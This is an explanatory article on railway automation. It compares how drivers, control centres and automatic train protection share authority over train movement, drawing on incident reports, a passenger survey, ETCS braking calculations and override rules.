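| Release | Starts the train at stations; needs a controller's authority after a signalling failure | Starts the train at stations; control staff order automatic running to resume after an incident |

Braking often comes too late to avoid an obstacle, whoever does it, according to MLIT's 2022 report on automatic operation, quoted in Hiraguri (2025), *提言に対する補足資料* ("Supplementary Material to the Recommendations"). Japanese railway law does not require drivers to look for obstacles, though in practice they sound the horn and brake when they see one.

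This limit applies equally to a GoA2.5 attendant, who can therefore deal with an obstacle almost as well as a driver can. The attendant is at a greater disadvantage after the train has stopped. If a train catches fire in a tunnel and ATO fails, a Docklands agent may be able to drive it to a platform, but a GoA2.5 attendant has to evacuate it or wait for a driver.

A person on board can also let a vehicle move again too soon. Kato describes a self-driving bus that stopped automatically at a junction in Tokyo's Paralympic village in 2021 when it detected a guide. The operator on board checked that it was safe and restarted the bus, which then hit a visually impaired athlete crossing the road. Kato concluded that automated vehicles need to be kept apart from people and traffic, but the operator was also wrong to override the automatic stop.

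### What passengers prefer

Unions often argue on behalf of passengers. For *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report*, Lo, Kusumastuti and colleagues (2026) surveyed passengers directly, as part of work for the EU's railway research partnership. They recruited volunteers through social media and also used a commercial panel, whose members they paid €1.50 each. After exclusions, they had 519 respondents from 23 European countries, who answered in one of five languages.

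The survey described each grade of automation and asked which would be most acceptable for the respondent's own travel:

| Grade | Share choosing it as most acceptable |
|---|---|
| GoA1, driver operates the train | 10% |
| GoA2, driver supervises automatic driving | 36% |
| GoA3, staff on board but no driver at the front | 47% |
| GoA4, no staff required on board | 7% |

Support dropped sharply once there was no guarantee of staff on board. Lo and colleagues attribute this to concerns about safety, the absence of staff, reliability and cyberattacks. People were less likely to prefer the higher grades of automation if they attached more importance to having staff on board, worried about cyberattacks or felt generally uneasy about autonomous trains. In the earlier studies the team reviewed, passengers feared having to deal with an assault or illness alone and did not trust remote staff to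 help.

The figures are better evidence that passengers want help than that they want someone to overrule the automation. Slightly more people chose GoA3, where nobody has to sit at the front, than GoA1 and GoA2 combined. But one of the earlier studies, by Arzer and colleagues (2024), found that passengers felt safer with staff who could take control of the train.

Lo and colleagues overstate their result when they say that only 7 per cent of respondents accepted fully unattended trains. Respondents chose the grade they found most acceptable, so someone who chose GoA3 might also be willing to ride at GoA4. On a separate question about human versus autonomous operation, 53 per cent had no preference, 35 per cent preferred a human and 12 per cent preferred automation.

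The sample was also not representative of Europe. Nearly half the respondents lived in southern Europe, and 61 per cent were men. Women were more likely to prefer human drivers, so a balanced sample might have shown more support for keeping drivers.

Even a perfect sample of passengers could not show whether staff make trains safer, because few passengers can know how often door sensors fail or how quickly an attendant would reach them. A feature can also reassure passengers without making them safer. A 2017 study by Fraszczyk and Mulley, which the team reviewed, found that 60 per cent of participants wanted a visible driver's cab even on a fully autonomous train, where it would serve no operational purpose. Lo and colleagues suggest that future research look at people who already ride GoA4 trains, whose views may have changed with experience.

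### Distance, doors and divided attention

A person on board may still be far from the trouble. Kato notes that other Japanese companies already run ten-car trains with only a driver. If each car is 20 metres long, walking the length of the train at one metre per second takes more than three minutes, and longer through a crowd. *Organising for Passenger Safety in the Face of Automation*, from the ITF, the international federation of transport unions, quotes the Sydney driver Bob Newham's warning that if a passenger fell beside a driver-only train while the cab door was closed, "no-one's going to hear you scream." Newham was arguing against driver-only trains, but the same objection applies to relying on a single attendant in a closed front cab.

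Staff can also make mistakes with the doors. Vance Tsuda, project director of Honolulu's Skyline, told the Associated Press that a person is far more likely than a fully automated system to overlook an open door and clear a train to leave. Skyline runs unattended and reports no crashes or injuries from automation.

An incident on the Docklands line partly supports Tsuda. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Dangerous train door incident at Bank station on the Docklands Light Railway* (2017) describes how a door closed on the drawstring of a passenger's coat. The agent did not see it, and the train left four seconds later. The passenger got partly out of the coat before the train pulled it away, and was unhurt. Automatic dispatch with the same doors would not have prevented this. In tests, the door sensors detected a rigid object only a millimetre wide but missed thin, flexible ones such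 as a drawstring. Investigators therefore repeated their advice that staff should look along the doors before a train leaves.

The agent's position made that check harder. Agents normally close the doors from a panel beside one of them, where looking along the train gives them the best view of the passengers. This agent believed that the automatic operation had a fault and had given up that view to monitor it from the front. The agent had to rely instead on a platform camera, which was pointing the wrong way and did not show the leading door. Investigators found no sign of a fault in the automatic operation.

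A railway can provide some emergency help without putting anyone in the cab. Randy Clarke, chief executive of Washington's transit authority, says workers will still have to respond to emergencies even if trains can run without them. Whether that is enough depends on how quickly they can reach a stopped train. The claim that a person must be able to overrule the automation needs separate evidence that someone watching would notice a failure in time to act. Drivers were on board when train protection failed near Fort Totten in Washington in 2009 and at Joo Koon in Singapore in 2017, but the trains still collided.

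## The case for placing authority in a control centre

Operators of unattended lines give a control centre most of the authority over a train. A few people there supervise the whole line. The operators argue that controllers see more than a driver can, that staff who no longer sit in cabs can go where passengers need them, and that fewer people can set a train moving by mistake.

### The operators' case

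A controller sees the position of every train, while a driver in a tunnel sees only the track ahead and learns about everything else by radio. When a train breaks down, the controller can hold the trains behind it at platforms, where passengers can get off, instead of letting them queue in the tunnel. Controllers on lines with drivers have the same view, but many of their orders have to go through a driver, who may mishear them or be busy. On a GoA4 line, they can send a command straight to the train.

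Running trains without drivers can free staff to handle problems. A hypothetical line that runs 30 trains at once needs 30 drivers in cabs, even if nothing goes wrong all day. Without drivers, the operator could post 15 people at stations and on trains to deal with a breakdown or an ill passenger, and still save half the wages. Qin Guodong of the China Association of Metros similarly argues, in a December 2026 article by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, that full automation shortens the gaps between trains and frees staff for maintenance and safety work. But an operator can also cut the posts, leaving nobody to send when something goes wrong.

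One argument for a control centre is that it leaves fewer chances to release a train by mistake. On a line with drivers or attendants, someone could overlook an open door at every departure, which is why Honolulu's Vance Tsuda considers partly automated systems less safe than fully automated ones. At GoA4, people decide whether to release a train only after a fault, and only a few of them have the authority to do so.

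However, each of those few can affect far more trains. A driver may start too soon but can start only their own train, while a controller can send a command to the wrong one. A central order can also be wrong for many trains at once, as in the fatal 1996 collision at Shady Grove, near Washington, when managers had barred drivers from switching to manual control in a snowstorm.

Unattended running is now common enough for operators to point to experience. Honolulu opened its Skyline in 2023 and extended it in 2025, and in October 2026 it still reported no crash or injury from automation. The line will be 19 miles long when complete, according to McMurray. China operates on a much larger scale, with 71 fully automatic lines in 25 cities by 30 June 2026, according to the association's figures. These lines totalled 2,074 km, of which 1,925 km ran at GoA4. They made up nearly 16 per cent of the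 country's urban rail network, and all those that opened in the first half of 2026 were GoA4 metros.

### Inside the control centre

On a GoA4 line, equipment and several people share the driver's old job. In a typical large control centre, one controller manages traffic, another diagnoses faults on trains, a third talks to passengers and a fourth looks after the power supply. On a small line, one person may do several of these jobs.

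For much of the day, none of them needs to act. On Tianjin's Line 8, which opened in late 2026, trains start up, leave the depot, run the service and operate their doors automatically. Monitoring equipment checks the trains' condition and warns of faults. In Wuhan, Line 5 trains drive themselves through a washing plant before shutting down for the night.

Controllers therefore spend much of their time monitoring a working system and have to act mainly when it fails. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Annual Report for 2024* advises railways that are automating to consider the effect on staff whose remaining tasks need human oversight.

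Controllers can send ordinary commands, such as holding a train at a platform, with a click or two. For a command that could endanger people, the controller usually selects the train and the command, sees the selection displayed, and then confirms it in a separate step. Some commands need a second person's approval. These checks work well against a slip of the hand, but less well if the controller has misunderstood which train is where, because the wrong selection will look right to the controller and perhaps to the second person too.

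### A train stops between stations

Suppose ATP stops an unattended train in a tunnel, 600 metres short of the next station, because one door no longer registers as closed and locked. The cause is probably a faulty switch, but the equipment cannot distinguish that from an open door. On some other lines, the train would continue to the platform before stopping.

An alarm on the controllers' screens shows the train's number and location, the state of its brakes and which door is involved. A camera picture from that car may appear beside it. From this the controllers can tell what stopped the train, but perhaps not whether a passenger forced the door or anyone climbed down onto the track.

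One controller holds the trains behind at stations while another talks to the passengers. The announcements matter for safety as well as comfort, because passengers who hear nothing are more likely to get out without permission. The controllers also try to clear the fault remotely. The commands below are typical, but each line has its own set.

| Command | Purpose | Response of the protection layer |
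|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Brake one train, or every train in an area | Always accepts it |
| Set a new route | Send other trains around the blockage | Refuses if the route conflicts with another |
| Close doors again, or restart equipment on the train | Clear the fault | Keeps the brakes on until its own checks pass |
| Resume | Let the train continue normally | Refuses without a movement authority and proof that the doors are closed |
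| Creep | Bring the train slowly to the next platform after certain faults | Accepts it only in set conditions and limits the speed |
| Reset train detection | Register a block as empty after a detection fault | Can check it only in part, because the detection itself has failed |

The last command needs the most care. The interlocking and ATP can reject a dangerous request if they have the trains' locations. When train detection fails, the controller has to supply that information. Railways therefore often require someone to look at the track, or a train to pass through slowly, before the block returns to normal use.

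In this case the controller sends the door another close command. If the switch now works, the check passes and the controller can let the train continue. If it still fails, the resume command has no effect, even if the controller is sure the door is shut.

Somebody then has to go to the train, unless a member of staff is already on board. Walking 600 metres at one metre per second takes ten minutes, and the person may first have to travel to the station. Before anyone enters the tunnel, the controllers must keep other trains away and, if the third rail is a danger, cut its power. Other problems that usually require a visit include brakes that won't release, a person or object under the train, and a failed radio link, which blocks every remote command.

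At the train, the member of staff pushes the door shut, locks it mechanically and operates a switch that removes the door from the safety check. The bypass is small because ATP still enforces the speed limit and keeps the train away from others, but ATP can no longer detect whether that door is closed. The member of staff reports to the control centre, and a controller releases the train. If automatic driving has also failed, a qualified person drives the train to a platform using the manual controls.

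Release in this situation depends on both the person at the train, who can see the door, and the controller. Only the controller can see the rest of the line, but he or she has to trust the other person's report about the door.

An incident in Sydney on 2 April 2025 involved this kind of procedure. A driverless metro train left Chatswood station with a door open and reached 99 km/h before it stopped in the tunnel, where the door could be closed by hand, according to ONRSR, Australia's rail safety regulator. Sydney Metro's chief executive, Peter Regan, attributed the incident to human error. He said in City Hub's *Sydney Metro Testing Begins in South-West as Door Incident Triggers Safety Review* that someone had manually overridden the door without fully following the procedure, so the door was not secure. The control centre then applied the emergency brakes.

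The control centre did stop the train, but only after it had reached nearly 100 km/h. ONRSR investigated the equipment that should prevent a train from drawing power with its doors open, the procedure for isolating a door, staff training, and how staff communicated about safety. The case weakens the argument that unattended operation leaves fewer people able to release a train by mistake. That argument holds for routine departures, but after a fault the decision again depends on people, who may get much less practice at it than a driver or attendant who dispatches trains all day.

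### Driving from a desk

Metro staff can usually reach a stranded train from the next station. On a main line, the nearest qualified person may be an hour away by road, so researchers are developing ways to drive trains remotely. *Automation in Railway*, a paper from the German Aerospace Center, describes a new job for GoA3 and GoA4, the remote train operator, who would drive the train during a disruption from a place such as a control room. At GoA3, an attendant on board could help.

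France's TELLi project, which is designing a light train for rural lines, includes a desk for driving trains remotely. *Remote control desk in Industry 4.0 for train driver* (Michel, Richard and Berdal, 2024) describes three uses for it. The first is moving trains within a maintenance site, and the second is moving empty trains between a station and a maintenance site. The third is recovering a GoA4 train, possibly with passengers on board, that has stopped where it can no longer drive itself, for instance because its ATO has failed.

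To find out what the desk should provide, the team observed nine French drivers for about an hour and a half each. The drivers had an average of 14.6 years' experience. The observations could show what information drivers use, but not how well they would drive without it.

A remote driver can sense less than a driver on board. Depth and speed are harder to judge through a camera, and signs and obstacles are harder to spot. A driver on board can also hear wheels slipping or another train's whistle, feel the train accelerate and smell smoke. Michel and colleagues warn that a remote driver could miss a fire because they can't smell it, and that watching a moving picture while sitting still can cause nausea. Their suggestions include transmitting sound, making parts of the desk vibrate and overlaying speed limits on the video. They have left AI assistance out of the design for now, partly because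 drivers might trust it too much or too little.

Delay adds to these difficulties. The picture takes time to reach the driver, and the brake command takes time to reach the train:

stopping distance = *v* × (reaction time + total delay) + *v*² ÷ 2*a*

Here *v* is the train's speed and *a* is its braking rate. If a train travelling at 30 km/h (8.3 metres per second) slows by one metre per second every second, a driver on board who reacts in 1.5 seconds would stop it in about 47 metres. A remote driver with the same reaction time and half a second of delay would need about 51 metres. If the camera shows an obstacle clearly only from 50 metres, that delay is enough to make the train hit it.

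The remote driver can compensate for a steady delay by going slower. A frozen picture is more dangerous because it may keep showing a clear track. The desk therefore needs to detect old images and alert the driver.

If the link fails completely, the train has to brake by itself, much as a Metrorail train stopped when it lost its speed commands. Designers must choose how long the train waits before braking. In a two-second wait at 30 km/h, it travels another 17 metres with nobody in control, but a train that brakes at every brief interruption will keep stopping where radio coverage is poor.

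If ATP is still working, it makes remote driving much safer because it will stop the train short of the one in front, but it cannot stop the train for a fallen tree. Remote driving is least useful when a communications fault, such as a lost radio link, has stopped the train. The same fault may prevent anyone from driving it remotely, and staff will then have to travel to it.

### AutoHaul and the collision of May 2024

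Rio Tinto has placed authority in a control centre on a very different railway. Its unattended iron-ore trains in the Pilbara region run under the AutoHaul system and are supervised from Perth, more than 1,000 km away. The company launched AutoHaul in 2019 with a fleet of more than 200 locomotives, according to Ivolgina and Stolchnev's *Australia faces third accident with driverless locomotives in a year*. A loaded train can have three locomotives and 240 wagons.

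Ore trains are easier for controllers in one respect. They carry no passengers, so a stopped train can stand for hours while a crew drives to it. The empty country also allows last resorts that would be unacceptable on a metro. In 2018 an ore train belonging to another company, BHP, ran away in the Pilbara after its driver climbed down to inspect it, and the controllers deliberately derailed it by remotely switching the track.

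Just after midnight on 13 May 2024, an AutoHaul train hit a line of stationary wagons about 80 km from Karratha. The impact damaged three locomotives and 22 wagons, but nobody was hurt.

Early accounts conflicted over which train had been moving. In Mining Magazine's *Autonomous train derailment under investigation*, Rio Tinto described an autonomous train hitting stationary wagons, whereas the regulator first told the press that a recovery train had hit the ore train it was there to retrieve. ONRSR's *Annual Report 2023–2024* (2024) later described a collision between "an autonomous train and a loaded standing rake" (a set of coupled wagons), which agrees with Rio Tinto's account that the moving train was automated.

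ONRSR did not state in that report who had authorised the train to move. It was still investigating whether the way the operator managed system changes had affected safety. The national accident investigator, the ATSB, chose not to pursue the case, according to Mining Monthly's *Rio Tinto in the clear with ATSB but ONRSR still on case*.

The only detailed explanation comes from the workers' side, in the Mining and Energy Union's *A catastrophic failure of safety systems* (2024). According to the union, an autonomous train broke in two at about 8 pm after applying too much power over the top of a hill. A driver took the front part away, leaving 222 loaded wagons on the line. Crewed recovery locomotives waited at a siding for permission to approach, while six workers prepared to couple them to the wagons.

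That permission was an "On-Site" override. Controllers would send it to a train with a driver on board, who would then talk to the workers on the ground and stop short of them. The union believes that controllers mistakenly sent it to a loaded autonomous train to the south instead, which then drove into the back of the wagons. All six workers were at the other end of the wagons. Rio Tinto had told the press that nobody was in the vicinity.

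If the union is right, the collision happened because a release command was sent to the wrong train. A driver on the recovery locomotives could not have made that mistake. The union also points out that a supervisor had to check and approve the command, so two people would have missed the error. On a train with a driver, the equipment would have applied the brakes if the driver had not responded for 30 seconds.

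The override would also have been safe only if the train had a driver, a condition that nobody had built into the equipment. The union argues that it should never have been possible to send the override to a train in autonomous mode. A protection layer could enforce that rule, since the railway's systems must already track which trains are running unattended.

According to the union, Rio Tinto had introduced the override only recently, after an earlier collision. ONRSR's interest in how the operator managed change is consistent with this account but does not confirm it. Rio Tinto reportedly suspended the override after the later collision, but this does not confirm the account either, because a careful operator would suspend a suspect command while it investigated. Trains' *Australian mining railroad reopens after autonomous train collision* reported that the company said it was confident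 in its signalling, AutoHaul and operating procedures.

According to the union, workers heard a radio warning of a possible collision at about 12:10 am, and the collision came at about 12:23. It is hard to explain why the train was not stopped in that time, since even a train slowing by only 0.1 metres per second every second would stop from 80 km/h in under four minutes. Either the controllers did not know which train to stop, or they had no effective way to command it to stop, and these faults need different remedies.

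### The safety record of unattended lines

Honolulu's clean record is real evidence, but three years on one line is too little to say much about rare accidents. If a line had one accident a year on average, it would still have about a 5 per cent chance of getting through three years without any:

chance of no accidents = *e*⁻³ ≈ 0.05

The record therefore makes an accident rate much above one a year unlikely, but it is consistent with one accident every five or ten years. Some faults take far longer to appear. The Yokohama line where a train set off in the wrong direction in 2019 had been open for almost 30 years.

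China's 1,925 km of GoA4 lines should provide much better evidence, since so many trains run on them every day. But the length of the lines does not measure their safety. A useful measure would be the number of accidents per kilometre travelled by trains or per passenger journey, counting the same kinds of accident on lines with and without drivers.

Australian figures show how hard it can be to compare the safety of automated and driven trains, even when a national regulator collects reports. ONRSR's *Rail Safety Report 2023–2024* (2024) counts five collisions on running lines in the year of the Pilbara accident. None involved a passenger train, and nobody died or was seriously injured. With so few collisions, one more or one fewer would greatly change any comparison, which would also require the distance each group of trains had travelled.

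The same caution applies to AutoHaul's other accidents. The 2024 collision followed two derailments of Rio Tinto's autonomous trains in less than a year. Other mining companies in the region had reported derailments too, and a broken rail or a worn wheel can derail a train with or without a driver.

A lower accident rate on GoA4 metro lines would not by itself show that control centres make better decisions than drivers. Many of these lines are new, with modern trains and track, and many run entirely in tunnels or on viaducts. Many also have platform doors, which would prevent falls and suicides just as well on a line with drivers. Washington's nearly $1 billion Red Line plan, which could allow trains without operators from 2033, includes platform doors. If deaths on the track then fall, the doors will probably be the main reason.

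Lines that switch from drivers to unattended operation offer a better comparison because the tunnels and stations stay the same, but they can still mislead. Paris fitted platform doors to Line 1 as part of its conversion, so a simple before-and-after count would mix the effects of the doors and the automation. Nuremberg's U2 line is more informative because the city converted it without full platform doors and relied on equipment that detects people on the track.

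ATP keeps trains apart at both GoA2 and GoA4, so collisions between trains mostly test the protection layer. The accidents most relevant to the choice between a driver and a control centre are those in which someone on board might have acted differently: a train leaving with a door open, setting off towards an obstacle, or standing in a tunnel while passengers wait for help. By that measure, Taichung and Chatswood count against unattended operation. Every departure on which a tired attendant would have missed an open door counts in its favour, but those departures leave no accident report, so a list of known accidents will tend to understate what automation prevents.

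## The case for a protection layer that outranks drivers and controllers

Drivers and controllers both make mistakes, so signalling engineers would give neither the final decision on whether a train may move. In their view, whoever is driving only proposes a movement. The protection layer, meaning the interlocking and automatic train protection (ATP), allows or blocks it. It applies the same test to a tired driver, a controller in a hurry and a faulty computer, so none of them has to be infallible.

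The engineers' case depends on ATP having a much simpler job than the driver. A driver has to stop the train at the right spot on the platform, on time, smoothly and without wasting energy, while watching for anything unusual. ATP only has to calculate, from a few measurements and a formula, whether the train would stop before the end of its movement authority if the brakes came on now. Engineers can write down exactly what the equipment should do and check that it does it, which nobody can do for the whole of a driver's job.

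### Why the driver's replacement needs less proof

The European Train Control System (ETCS) is the standard form of ATP on European main lines. EUG's *ERTMS/ATO Operational Requirements* (2023), written for a group of railways that use ETCS, states that automatic train operation (ATO) "is not a safety critical system" at any grade of automation. ATO may drive only where ETCS is guaranteeing the train's safe movement. Any new safety function that automatic driving requires must go to ETCS or another safety system. The railways have agreed these requirements for GoA1 and GoA2, but those for GoA3 and GoA4 are still provisional.

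Some arithmetic shows how much this arrangement saves. Under the EU's common safety method, a technical failure that could directly kill several people should happen no more than once in a billion hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). Suppose that ATO tries to drive too fast once in 10,000 hours, or about once every 14 months of continuous running. Suppose also that ATP develops a dangerous fault at a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, and that such a fault could go unnoticed for 1,000 hours. The chance that ATP is out of action at any given moment is then at most one in a million:

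accident rate = ATO errors per hour × chance that ATP has failed = 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

This is ten times better than the target, even though the driving equipment is fairly unreliable. Without ATP, the driving equipment would have to make dangerous errors 100,000 times less often to meet the target. The Victoria line followed the same principle by separating its safety signals from its driving signals.

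*Safety analysis for ATO functions* (2025), produced for Europe's Rail, tested how far the principle applies to the equipment planned for GoA3 and GoA4 on main lines. Specialists from Hitachi, Siemens, Alstom and several national railways considered what would happen if each output of each function was incorrect, or came too early, too late, at the wrong time or not at all. They then looked for safeguards outside the automation that would prevent an accident, and relaxed the reliability target to account for them.

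They found that ETCS completely controls the hazards of speeding and running past the end of a movement authority, provided that staff have entered its data correctly. But they could not confirm that the driving module as a whole can stay at "basic integrity", the lowest safety level. That level applies when a railway can tolerate a dangerous failure about every 11 years.

Besides driving the train, a driving module starts the door sequence and requests the brake that holds the train still at a platform. If that brake fails to come on at a sloping platform, the train may roll while passengers are stepping off. ETCS brakes a train that moves unintentionally, but someone may have fallen by then.

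The designers want to keep the module at the lowest level, partly because the same module has to work on GoA2 lines. Europe's Rail suggests adding independent safeguards, or having a more reliable module supervise the driving module's dangerous outputs. Either remedy applies the engineers' principle again by adding a check for the hazards that ATP does not cover. The engineers' claim therefore holds well for keeping trains apart, but less well for the other duties staff give up at the higher grades.

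The division of work can also be less clear in practice than on paper. *Shift2Rail IP 5 ARCC Demonstrator data*, from the German freight company DB Cargo, describes tests in which ATO drove an existing vehicle under ETCS. Test drivers stepped in because of deficiencies in the automatic control. DB Cargo concluded that the concept was viable, but that someone still had to settle which system was responsible for each part of train control.

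### How ATP decides when to brake

ERA's *Introduction to ETCS Braking Curves* (2020) describes how the onboard computer on a train fitted with ETCS allows for measurement error. The computer measures the train's position, speed and acceleration. It assumes the front of the train is as far forward as the possible error allows, and it adds a margin to the measured speed, about 3 per cent at 160 km/h.

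The onboard computer also needs a movement authority. Railway News' *What is ETCS?* describes how, where ETCS works by radio, a trackside computer calculates this authority based on which sections of track ahead are occupied. The trackside computer then transmits it to the train. Simpler installations pass the information through transponders fixed between the rails.

For each distance from the point where the train must stop, the onboard computer calculates the highest speed from which the emergency brake could still stop the train in time, allowing for slopes. These speeds form the braking curve. Several times a second, the computer also works out how far the train would travel if the emergency brake came on at that moment, and compares that with the distance left.

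ETCS gives a human driver time to act first. The cab display shows an indication nine seconds before the permitted speed starts to fall. A driver who then exceeds the permitted speed hears a warning and has about four seconds to respond. Some trains apply the ordinary brakes next, because frequent emergency braking can damage the train and track. At the last limit, ETCS will, in ERA's words, "bypass the human in charge" and apply the emergency brake. ATO doesn't need the warnings, but it must keep the train within the same limits.

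In ERA's example of a three-coach train running at 160 km/h down a slight slope, with these allowances, the first indication comes 2,107 metres before the stopping point. The driver's 13 seconds account for 578 of those metres.

### What slippery rail does to the calculation

The full ETCS model has many terms, but the stopping-distance formula from the remote-driving example contains the important ones:

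distance = *v* × *t* + *v*² ÷ 2*a*

This time *t* is the delay before the brakes take full effect. Take a train at 144 km/h (40 metres per second) that slows by one metre per second every second. The delay is 3.5 seconds, which is ERA's figure for the three-coach train:

40 × 3.5 + 40² ÷ (2 × 1) = 140 + 800 = 940 metres

Now suppose that slippery rail halves the deceleration:

40 × 3.5 + 40² ÷ (2 × 0.5) = 140 + 1,600 = 1,740 metres

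If the computer had relied on the first figure, it would have applied the brakes 940 metres before the end of the movement authority. The train would have passed that point at about 102 km/h and stopped 800 metres beyond it.

For this reason ETCS never assumes that a train will brake at its nominal rate:

guaranteed deceleration = nominal deceleration × dry-rail factor × wet-rail factor

The dry-rail factor allows for variation between brake parts and for some of them failing. In ERA's example of a high-speed train it is roughly 0.8, chosen so that only one emergency stop in a billion should turn out worse. The wet-rail factor in the same example is 0.893. Multiplied together, the two factors mean the computer relies on about 71 per cent of the nominal braking. With that margin, the train in the worked example would start braking about 1,270 metres out instead of 940. If the rail halved the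 train's deceleration, the train would still overrun by about 470 metres.

Railways can allow for worse conditions, but only if someone identifies them first. ERA's (2024) braking curve calculator has an input for a stretch of track with reduced adhesion. EUG requires ATO to report changes in adhesion to the trackside equipment, which can then send new running times to other automatic trains in the area.

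Wider margins slow a line and reduce the number of trains it can carry, because a train that has to brake earlier needs a longer gap in front of it. Engineers at AŽD, a Czech signalling company, found that ETCS can intervene even when a train is already braking gently and would stop well short of its limit. Their paper *ETCS Braking curves* attributes this to two assumptions that make the curves more restrictive than necessary.

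The people who set the margins have authority over the protection layer that no driver or controller has. The track manager decides how confident the system must be in the brakes and how much to allow for wet rail, while the train company supplies the brake data. On trains with varying wagons, staff instead enter a single percentage for braking power, and the track manager can adjust the resulting braking curve to suit the line's older signals. ERA reports that railways could not agree on default values for this adjustment. An optimistic setting weakens the protection of every train that uses it, so it can put more trains at risk than one driver's misjudgment of the rail.

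### What makes the layer independent

The calculated rate of one accident in ten billion hours is valid only if ATO and ATP fail for unrelated reasons. Engineers try to ensure this in several ways.

Automatic train protection (ATP) runs on its own hardware, so it keeps working if the driving computer fails. Safety-critical computers commonly perform each calculation on two or more processors and apply the brakes if the results disagree. Older signalling used relays that dropped open under their own weight when the current failed, which turned the signal red.

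Such designs need a safe state to fall back to. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020), which contains the US rules on train control, defines a safe state as one that cannot cause death, injury or damage when the system fails. A train stopped in a smoky tunnel does not meet that definition.

ATO and ETCS also use partly separate data. ATO gets its timetable and track description from its own trackside equipment, while ETCS receives its limits through the signalling. A mistake in ATO's track description may make a train stop in the wrong place, but it does not raise the speed that ETCS permits. At GoA2, ATO has to disengage if its description does not match the track.

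Because ATP's task is narrow, engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that its software meets the specification, instead of relying on tests alone. They did so for the safety software of Paris's Line 14, an unattended metro line that opened in 1998. Such a proof rules out many programming errors, but it cannot show that the specification included every hazard.

Testing matters after opening too, because it limits how long a hidden fault can last. In the earlier calculation, cutting that time from 1,000 hours to 100 would reduce the accident rate by a factor of ten. The Europe's Rail analysis assumes a daily test of even the train's horn, unless sensors check the horn whenever it sounds.

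The separation is never complete, however, because the two systems share some inputs. Suppose that one in every thousand of ATO's dangerous errors comes from a wrong input that also misleads ATP:

accident rate from shared errors = 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷ per hour

This is 100 times worse than the target, and making ATP itself more reliable would not help.

Train data are one such input, because EUG specifies that ATO takes them from ETCS. Under the operating rules in ERA (2019), staff type in the train's length, maximum speed and braking percentage if these are not already stored on board. If they enter too high a braking percentage, ATO brakes too late and ETCS also intervenes too late.

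Both systems also use the same brakes. ERA points out that the target of one dangerous failure in a billion hours covers only whether ETCS commands the brakes when it should, given the information it has, and not whether the brakes then work.

Sabotage is a different kind of threat, and Europe's Rail left it out of its analysis. Fail-safe design assumes that faults are random and unrelated, according to *Railroads as Cyber-Physical Systems* (Athar, Kamal and colleagues, 2026). An attacker can cause several failures at once or send false data that look normal, so the equipment may apply correct logic to untrustworthy inputs. Athar and colleagues add that a compromised supplier or software update could affect functions that appear to be independent.

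In a 2023 attack in Poland, people stopped trains by transmitting a radio command that needed no authentication, so anyone with suitable equipment could send it. Letting almost anyone stop a train is sensible if the worst result is a delay, but it makes disruption easy. False commands that move equipment are more dangerous. In the Polish city of Łódź in 2008, someone reportedly used a modified remote control to change tram points, and a tram derailed.

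### Lawful ways round the layer

Protection equipment fails, and passengers would be stranded if trains could never move without it. Designers and regulators therefore allow exceptions that replace part of the protection with someone's permission, a lower speed or both.

| Way round | Who must agree | What limit remains | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETCS override, for passing the end of a movement authority | The signaller, by a formal instruction | A speed cap | After a set time or distance, once the train has passed the point, or when a new authority or stop order arrives |
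| ETCS "staff responsible" mode, for driving without a movement authority | The signaller, except when starting on some lines with trackside signals | A speed cap and a maximum distance; the driver normally drives on sight | On lines without signals, at the next stop marker unless the signaller has authorised more |
| Cut-out switch on Washington's Metrorail, as of 2009 | No second person's approval is built into the switch; rules allow its use only if faults rule out the other modes | None from ATP | When someone restores the switch |
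| US train whose protection fails or is cut out on the way | Nobody in advance if the system fails by itself; a person who cuts it out needs authorisation | A speed cap that depends on the signalling and cargo | At the next designated repair point, if equipment on the train is defective |

#### Override and staff responsible mode

ERA's *Authorising the passing of an EOA (OVR)* describes how a train is allowed past an "end of authority" (EOA), the point where ETCS would normally make it stop. The signaller first checks that the route is ready and looks for any speed restrictions. The driver then receives the instruction, checks the speed limit and selects the override, and from then on is "fully responsible" for driving the train.

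The button works only if the train is slow enough, is in a suitable mode and has validated data. The signaller's instruction is not one of these conditions, so the equipment described in the handbook would not stop a driver from using the button without permission, although doing so would break a rule.

By contrast, the equipment does enforce the end of the override. If the time or distance runs out before the train reaches the stopping point, the driver has to select the override again. This automatic expiry protects against the common mistake of forgetting to turn something back on.

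Once past the stopping point, the train usually continues in staff responsible mode. ETCS still enforces a maximum speed but no longer has a movement authority to check the train against, so the driver has to drive on sight, slowly enough to stop short of any obstruction.

Under the rules that ERA published, a signaller who can establish that the track is clear may exempt the driver even from driving on sight. Where national rules allow it, one instruction can also cover several stop markers in a row. Each relaxation saves time but makes the movement more dependent on the signaller being right. Drivers also have to keep track of which protections are active in each mode, and Tonk and colleagues cite confusion between modes as an example of what could lead to an unsafe action at GoA2.

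These procedures were written for trains with drivers. ERA's rules assume that the driver is in the cab whenever they require the driver to act. Europe's Rail's analysis assumes that GoA3 and GoA4 trains run automatically only when ETCS is in one of two modes that provide a movement authority, neither of which is staff responsible mode. If an unattended main-line train lost its authority and could not get another, the railway would need a person to drive it or a new procedure that works with nobody on board.

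#### Cut-out switches and the US rules

A cut-out switch like Metrorail's removes protection more completely, because ATP then imposes no speed limit. Such a switch also has no timer, so protection can stay off unnoticed, as it did on the Metrorail train in 2024.

The equivalent of ETCS on US main lines is positive train control (PTC), which covers nearly 59,000 miles of route. US regulations, as CustomsMobile reproduces them, count a system as "cut out" whether it disables itself on the way or an authorised person disables it. The train may continue, but the rule in eCFR's *PTC system use and failures* limits its speed according to what other protection is available:

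| Other protection on the line | Passenger trains | Most freight trains | Freight that is poisonous to inhale |
|---|---|---|---|
| No block signals | 40 mph | 40 mph | 30 mph |
| Block signals | 59 mph | 49 mph | 40 mph |
| Cab signals with automatic train control | 79 mph | 79 mph | 79 mph |

The crew must report the failure to a railroad officer as soon as it is safe and practicable. On lines where PTC is the only way to send the crew binding instructions, the railroad must also clear an absolute block ahead, a stretch that no other train may enter. Until it does, the train must keep to restricted speed, slow enough for the crew to stop short of an obstruction.

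The rule works less well for a failure that affects a whole line. It once let railroads disable positive train control (PTC) temporarily for repairs and run trains whose PTC had failed to start before departure, but those exceptions expired two years after the deadline for installing the system. The Federal Railroad Administration, which regulates US railway safety, acknowledged in *Positive Train Control Systems* (2024) that its rules did not adequately cover such outages and proposed strict conditions for them.

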